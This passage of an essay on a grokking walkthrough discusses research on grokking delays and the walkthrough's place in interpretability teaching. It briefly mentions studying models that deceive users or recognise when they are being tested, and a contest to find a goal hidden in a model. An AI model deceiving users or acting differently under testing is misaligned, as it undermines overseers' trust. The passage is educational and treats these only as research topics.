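Slingshots can't be the general explanation for why networks like the walkthrough's generalise late, because many of the paper's one-layer networks grokked without any. Nanda and colleagues could also produce slingshots in a one-layer network by computing the loss less precisely, which pointed to a numerical cause. *Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) has since explained that cause. Normally, the gradients across all the answers sum to zero. Softmax Collapse removes the right answer's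 gradient but leaves the tiny gradients of the wrong answers, so the output weights drift together in one direction. The features feeding into them drift in the opposite direction, and each drift speeds up the other. Eventually the right answer's lead on some example falls below the rounding threshold, and its gradient suddenly returns. By then Adam's divisor is tiny, so the resulting update is typically about 50 times larger than the one before.

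Computing just the loss in 64-bit arithmetic removed the spikes, so they are a side effect of finite precision. Even so, each spike on modular division came with a step up in test accuracy. Nanda and colleagues had guessed that slingshots act as a kind of regularisation when there is no weight decay, and that remains possible.

### Does the size of the weights set the delay?

The studies disagree about whether shrinking weights cause grokking or merely accompany it. *The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) proved that, in the limit of very small learning rates and weight decay, gradient descent after memorisation in effect minimises the size of the weights while keeping the training loss at zero. But some networks grok while their weights grow, so this can't be the only way grokking happens.

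Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested whether the weight norm affects how late a network generalises. They trained a small network without attention on modular addition and recorded its weight norm when it grokked, which varied by only 1–2% as they changed the amount of data. They then trained it again with the norm held at different multiples of that value. The network grokked at every norm they tested within 15% of the usual value, but the time it took grew exponentially with the norm. By their fitted formula, a 10% higher norm roughly doubles the wait. Rescaling the weights only once had little effect, because training soon brought the norm back.

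So in this set-up, weight norm controls when the network generalises rather than whether it can. The same law held, with a steeper exponent, in a one-layer attention model without LayerNorm, which is close to the walkthrough's design. Adding LayerNorm changed the effect, because weight size then no longer determines output size. Truong and colleagues saw Fourier structure form while the norm was falling, which fits the paper's phases, but this is only a correlation because they did not intervene on the circuits.

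### What is specific to this set-up

Networks can learn modular addition without this delay. When Prieto and colleagues represented each number by a random string of 14 bits instead of its own symbol, memorising became harder, and training and test accuracy rose together. In the paper's experiments, networks trained on at least 60% of the table modulo 113 generalised immediately. Modulo 401, none of the networks grokked. Those trained on 5% or 10% of the table never generalised, and the rest did so immediately.

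For addition modulo 53, the usual weight decay of 1 was not enough to make the network generalise, and Nanda and colleagues had to raise it to 5. They suggest that the network can memorise so few pairs without large weights. The need for stronger weight decay seems to conflict with Varma and colleagues' finding that the critical amount of data doesn't depend on the strength of weight decay, unless a weight decay of 1 would also have worked with more training.

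The claim that the network needs regularisation therefore applies specifically to training with cross-entropy loss, a small training set and standard methods. The claim that progress begins before test accuracy rises has wider support. Gromov tracked how periodic the weights were in a network without attention, trained with AdamW, and found that periodicity increased from the start of training and accelerated as grokking began.

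Nanda and colleagues say their measures explain the transition but give no general way to predict when it will happen. The measures also took a lot of manual work to find and apply only to small networks on this one task. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), a later paper from the same group as Truong and colleagues, reports that the delay is inversely proportional to the strength of weight decay over an intermediate range. The delay also grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the norm after memorising and the norm after generalising. But the norm after generalising varies with the modulus and the weight decay, so one has to estimate it from similar runs that have already grokked. The law is therefore more useful for forecasting the delay in another run of a familiar task than in a new task.

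## Has it helped to train researchers, and is it still a good place to start?

The replication gives a beginner a complete interpretability project on a network small enough to inspect in full. It is harder to tell how many people have learned from the three videos, because most of the evidence of use concerns the paper, or exercises that others wrote about the same circuit. Nanda still tells beginners to replicate papers, but he has changed his advice since 2023 and no longer recommends networks like this one for new research.

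### What a learner practises

Learners first have to train a network that groks, which takes some care over the amount of data and the weight decay. Those who don't want to wait can use a smaller run or skip training. 575-lab offers a run modulo 53 as well as one modulo 113. The smaller run trains on half the table and passes 90% test accuracy at epoch 1,637. Both runs come with a checkpoint for every 100 epochs, so learners can go straight to the analyses in parts 2 and 3.

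The next step is caching, which means saving the network's internal values as it runs. One TransformerLens command runs the network on a batch of inputs and stores every intermediate result under a name. This step also shows beginners early on how an average can hide a mechanism. Balcells ran all 12,769 pairs this way and first looked at the attention weights averaged over them. The "=" position gave half its attention to a, half to b and none to itself. That average is correct, but someone who saw only the average could conclude that the heads simply add up what they read from the two numbers. When Balcells arranged the same weights in a grid by a and b, they rose and fell with the inputs, and this variation lets attention do some of the multiplying.

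Balcells had a similar difficulty with the embedding, a table in which each row holds the 128 numbers that represent one input, such as 5. Balcells expected to plot rows, but the waves appear only in the columns, each of which contains one of those 128 numbers for all 113 inputs.

One can also study the weights without running any inputs. For each attention head, Balcells multiplied four tables together:

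$$W_E\,W_V\,W_O\,W_{in}$$

Here $W_E$ is the embedding, $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head reads and writes, and $W_{in}$ contains the neurons' input weights. The product is a 113 × 512 matrix that shows how much each input number would contribute to each neuron if the head attended only to that number. Its columns are periodic too.

The learner then needs a useful basis, a set of coordinates in which the pattern becomes simple. The Fourier transform provides one here because remainders wrap around to zero. Other networks usually need a different basis, and finding it is part of the research.

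The last skill is forming a hypothesis and trying to disprove it. A few lines of code can correctly add modulo 113 using the five key frequencies, but testing whether the network uses that formula requires ablations like those in part 2. arena-in-12-weeks' *Understanding models trained on small tasks*, an anonymous study plan, suggests keeping the same number of randomly chosen frequencies as a control and comparing the results. Before any test, Nanda recommends spending five minutes listing ways the hypothesis could be false.

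Nanda sorts research skills by how soon a learner gets feedback on them. Feedback comes within hours for writing and debugging an experiment, within weeks for deciding which experiment to run next, and only over months for finding good research problems. The replication mainly gives practice in the skills with fast feedback, because the original research already supplied the problem and an order of experiments that works. That suits a beginner, since Nanda advises learning those skills first and borrowing a problem from an existing paper.

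### What watching the authors adds

While coding in the walkthrough, Nanda and Smith discuss the kind of small research decisions that papers usually leave out. For example, they spend over two minutes of part 1 on why the network trains on only a fraction of the table.

Reading the code also clears up points that are unclear in prose. One reader of the paper didn't understand its two-dimensional Fourier transform until they looked at the authors' notebook, which writes out the waves explicitly instead of calling the standard library function.

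The walkthrough can't show how to find the method in the first place. Nanda and Smith know before they start that the network uses waves, so they know which plots to make. Nanda didn't know this when he began the original research, and has said that the trigonometric identities came as a surprise.

An earlier video, *Real-Time Research Recording* (Nanda, 2022), comes closer to this. In it, Nanda investigated whether a small transformer given no information about word order could work out the order for itself, which he didn't know in advance. He found that a two-layer transformer could. The recording includes 15 minutes of debugging spikes in the loss, and Nanda wanted viewers to see how long things take and how often they go wrong. Even so, he had picked a small, self-contained question that would make a good example.

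Garrett Baker said the walkthrough made him realise that his own experiments had lacked a theory of what the network was doing. He had multiplied weights together and plotted the results, but when a plot looked interesting, he didn't know what to ask next. In reply, Nanda recommended repeatedly making and testing hypotheses. He also described the harder approach of applying a standard set of tools first and forming a hypothesis from the results. Another viewer, Logan Riggs, said he watched with a group of five, who paused the video to predict what would come next.

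These comments are about a different video and come from people keen enough to write them, so they are only indirect evidence for the walkthrough. The group's method would still work well with it. A viewer who pauses before each plot and writes down a prediction faces some of the uncertainty that the authors no longer have.

### Who has used it

At one count, part 1 had 4,379 views and 109 likes on Nanda's YouTube channel, which then had about 6,760 subscribers. That is a respectable audience for a technical tutorial, though a view may last one minute or the full half-hour. The research itself reached far more people, and Nanda put its Twitter audience at 300,000 views.

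At least one researcher whom Nanda supervised at MATS, a research training programme, entered the field because of the paper. Less than a year after it came out, Nanda counted over 100 citations, though he thought a fair share were there only to show that the field exists. A course at Heidelberg covered the paper in January 2025, and a group at Stanford read it in February 2026.

Others have also explained the circuit, including Welch Labs in a video of more than half an hour, *The most complex model we actually understand* (2025). Its creators credit two notebooks for their code, one by Nanda and collaborators and one from the ARENA training programme, but do not list the walkthrough. Where the network does its multiplication is unsettled, and Stephen Welch writes in the technical notes that he found more evidence of it in the attention layer than in the MLP layer. Someone who repeats the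 analysis can therefore still reach their own view of the circuit.

### The ARENA exercises

The circuit's most lasting place in teaching is in ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator. Callum McDougall created the programme, an in-person course of four to five weeks whose exercises are all free online. In August 2026, *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (Kaieda, 2026) still listed "Grokking & Modular Arithmetic" among the 12 exercise sets in the chapter on transformers. According to arena-in-12-weeks, the set covers periodicity and the Fourier basis, then the circuit, then the analysis during training, which is roughly what parts 2 and 3 cover.

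The set probably draws more on Nanda's notebooks than on the videos. *How ARENA course material gets made* credits his tutorial notebooks as the basis for several sections of the transformer chapter, but doesn't specify which. It also describes how a developer turns a result into exercises by replicating it, splitting the code into small functions and removing some of them for students to write, so that each exercise tests one idea. Students often get a hint where the developer got stuck. The exercises are therefore better practice than the videos, because students write the steps themselves, but the videos have more room for the authors' reasons.

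Balcells started the set after finishing most of the ARENA materials with others at the Recurse Center, a retreat for programmers in New York. Balcells and Régis Schiavi chose it as an optional extra and found it harder than the rest of the course. Kaieda, who was working through a different set in the same chapter, got stuck mostly on array shapes and seldom on the mathematics. Balcells had similar trouble with the grid. Practice in rearranging arrays would probably help someone prepare for the walkthrough more than revising trigonometry.

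Neither course treats the set as essential. In its README, ARENA requires only the first two sets of the chapter, on building a transformer and on basic interpretability. For what comes next it weakly recommends three others:

- how the language model GPT-2 small works out which of two names should complete a sentence;
- superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions;
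- function vectors, internal signals that make a language model perform a particular task.

BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2*, part of an online course built on ARENA's materials, also lists modular arithmetic among its optional resources.

The newer exercises have moved further from toy tasks. *New ARENA material*, an announcement from early 2026, describes eight new sets on language models, covering subjects such as detecting deception from internal activations and testing whether apparent misbehaviour has a harmless explanation. By ARENA's standards, a good interpretability exercise should teach both theory and coding, need little computing power and belong to an active area of research. Modular addition easily meets the first two standards, but it meets the third less clearly than it did in 2023.

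AI coding tools have also changed the purpose of such an exercise. A learner can now ask an agent to replicate a paper, and *New ARENA material* recommends that more people use language models to get through the exercises faster, completing by hand only those that seem worthwhile. Guided exercises still offer tested code and a reason for each step, and some make learners look for errors, including one in which students work out why an experiment failed. Nanda, however, advises beginners to write the code themselves when learning a new library, with a language model as a tutor. This seems right for the walkthrough, because people learn little from finished plots if they did not have to decide what to plot.

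### Nanda's changed advice

Nanda's list of open problems once offered variants of this task as beginner projects. About a year after the paper came out, he reviewed the research on LessWrong and said he was proud of it, mainly because it showed that one can recover an unexpected algorithm from a trained network. But he also thought people often overrated it. In his view, the techniques are specific to modular addition and of little use on real models, and grokking is fragile, so it may be a misleading picture of how language models learn. He also thought people underestimate how much harder it is to interpret even a one-layer language model.

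By September 2025, Nanda was listing toy models trained on algorithmic tasks among the field's past fads, citing his own grokking work as the example. He argued that researchers already know such models are sometimes interpretable, and that the models are so artificial that more detailed findings about them are unlikely to apply elsewhere. Interpretability researchers also have better alternatives now. They once had little to practise on except problems like modular addition, but they can now study models that deceive users or recognise when someone is testing them.

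The walkthrough could still serve as an exercise under the same advice. Nanda tells newcomers to spend at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. He recommends replicating and extending a paper as a first project, and says people needn't worry about novelty or fads at this stage because the aim is to learn. He also recommends his research walkthroughs for their pace, about one new plot every few minutes when experiments are quick.

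Modular addition is not one of his suggested projects, however. Those involve language models, for example finding the internal direction that makes a model refuse a request. The techniques he calls essential also differ from most of those in the walkthrough:

| Technique | What it does |
|---|---|
| Activation patching | replaces an internal value with one from another input to see what changes |
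| Linear probes | test whether a simple weighted sum of activations reveals a concept |
| Sparse autoencoders | break activations down into more readable features |
| Maximally activating examples | show which inputs a neuron or feature responds to most |

Ablation is close to activation patching, so the walkthrough gives some preparation for that. It gives much less for the others.

This advice reflects a change in what Nanda thinks interpretability can achieve. He leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, and used to be excited about reverse-engineering whole models. He now calls complete reverse-engineering "basically doomed", because models seem to combine some understandable high-level structure with a very long tail of minor heuristics. He prefers to judge interpretability by whether it beats simpler methods at something useful. One test he likes is a contest in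 which teams search for a goal that researchers have hidden in a model. The first such contest had an ambiguous result, because teams using interpretability came first and third, while a team without access to the model's internals came second.

Nanda thinks interpretability is already starting to be useful in leading language models. He notes that linear probes are a competitive way to monitor a system for things like users trying to make bioweapons, and that they take little compute. He also finds it somewhat embarrassing that the only technique that seems very helpful so far is a decade old.

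### The case for toy models

People who still teach with toy models value them because an answer can be checked. Google PAIR argues that starting small makes it easier to develop intuitions, but accepts that it isn't yet clear how to apply the techniques to the largest models. Nanda's criticism is compatible with this, since a task can build intuition without leading to new discoveries.

Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* are a natural next step after the walkthrough. They make up for its main weakness because the learner has to decide where to look. Each month, the lab releases a small network trained on a task such as counting the distinct symbols in a list of ten. Participants get the weights and a starter notebook and have to find the algorithm themselves. The puzzles follow a similar monthly series that McDougall ran for ARENA.

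Researchers are also still studying modular arithmetic. Dalal, Rathod and Rangamani call it a useful test bed in *Sparse Fourier Regularization for Modular Arithmetic Models*. They penalised the network for using many frequencies in its embedding and output weights, which avoided grokking and made training up to three times faster. The paper behind the walkthrough had found that a similar penalty on the ordinary weights could not adequately replace weight decay, so the new penalty seems to have worked because they knew which basis to apply it in. This is a practical use of the circuit, but on a task whose solution researchers already knew.

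Nanda's scepticism has one exception, toy models designed to capture some property of real models. Anthropic's toy models of superposition, the source of much of the ARENA set on that subject, are a good example. Modular addition was not designed that way, though it may still share some structure with language models. A chapter of Welch Labs' video covers six-dimensional curved structures that Anthropic researchers found inside Claude Haiku, a language model in public use. This makes it less likely that circular representations are peculiar to small networks, but it is also a reason to study them directly in language models.

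Nanda's objections concern the value of further discoveries about these networks, and they don't imply that a beginner learns less from taking one apart. The main drawback for a learner is that the walkthrough takes time they could spend on language models. It is a poor first lesson, but a good early project for someone who has already built a transformer and learned TransformerLens, if they keep it to the one to five days that Nanda suggests for a throwaway project. A learner who is still deriving Fourier identities after a week would probably do better to move on to a language model.
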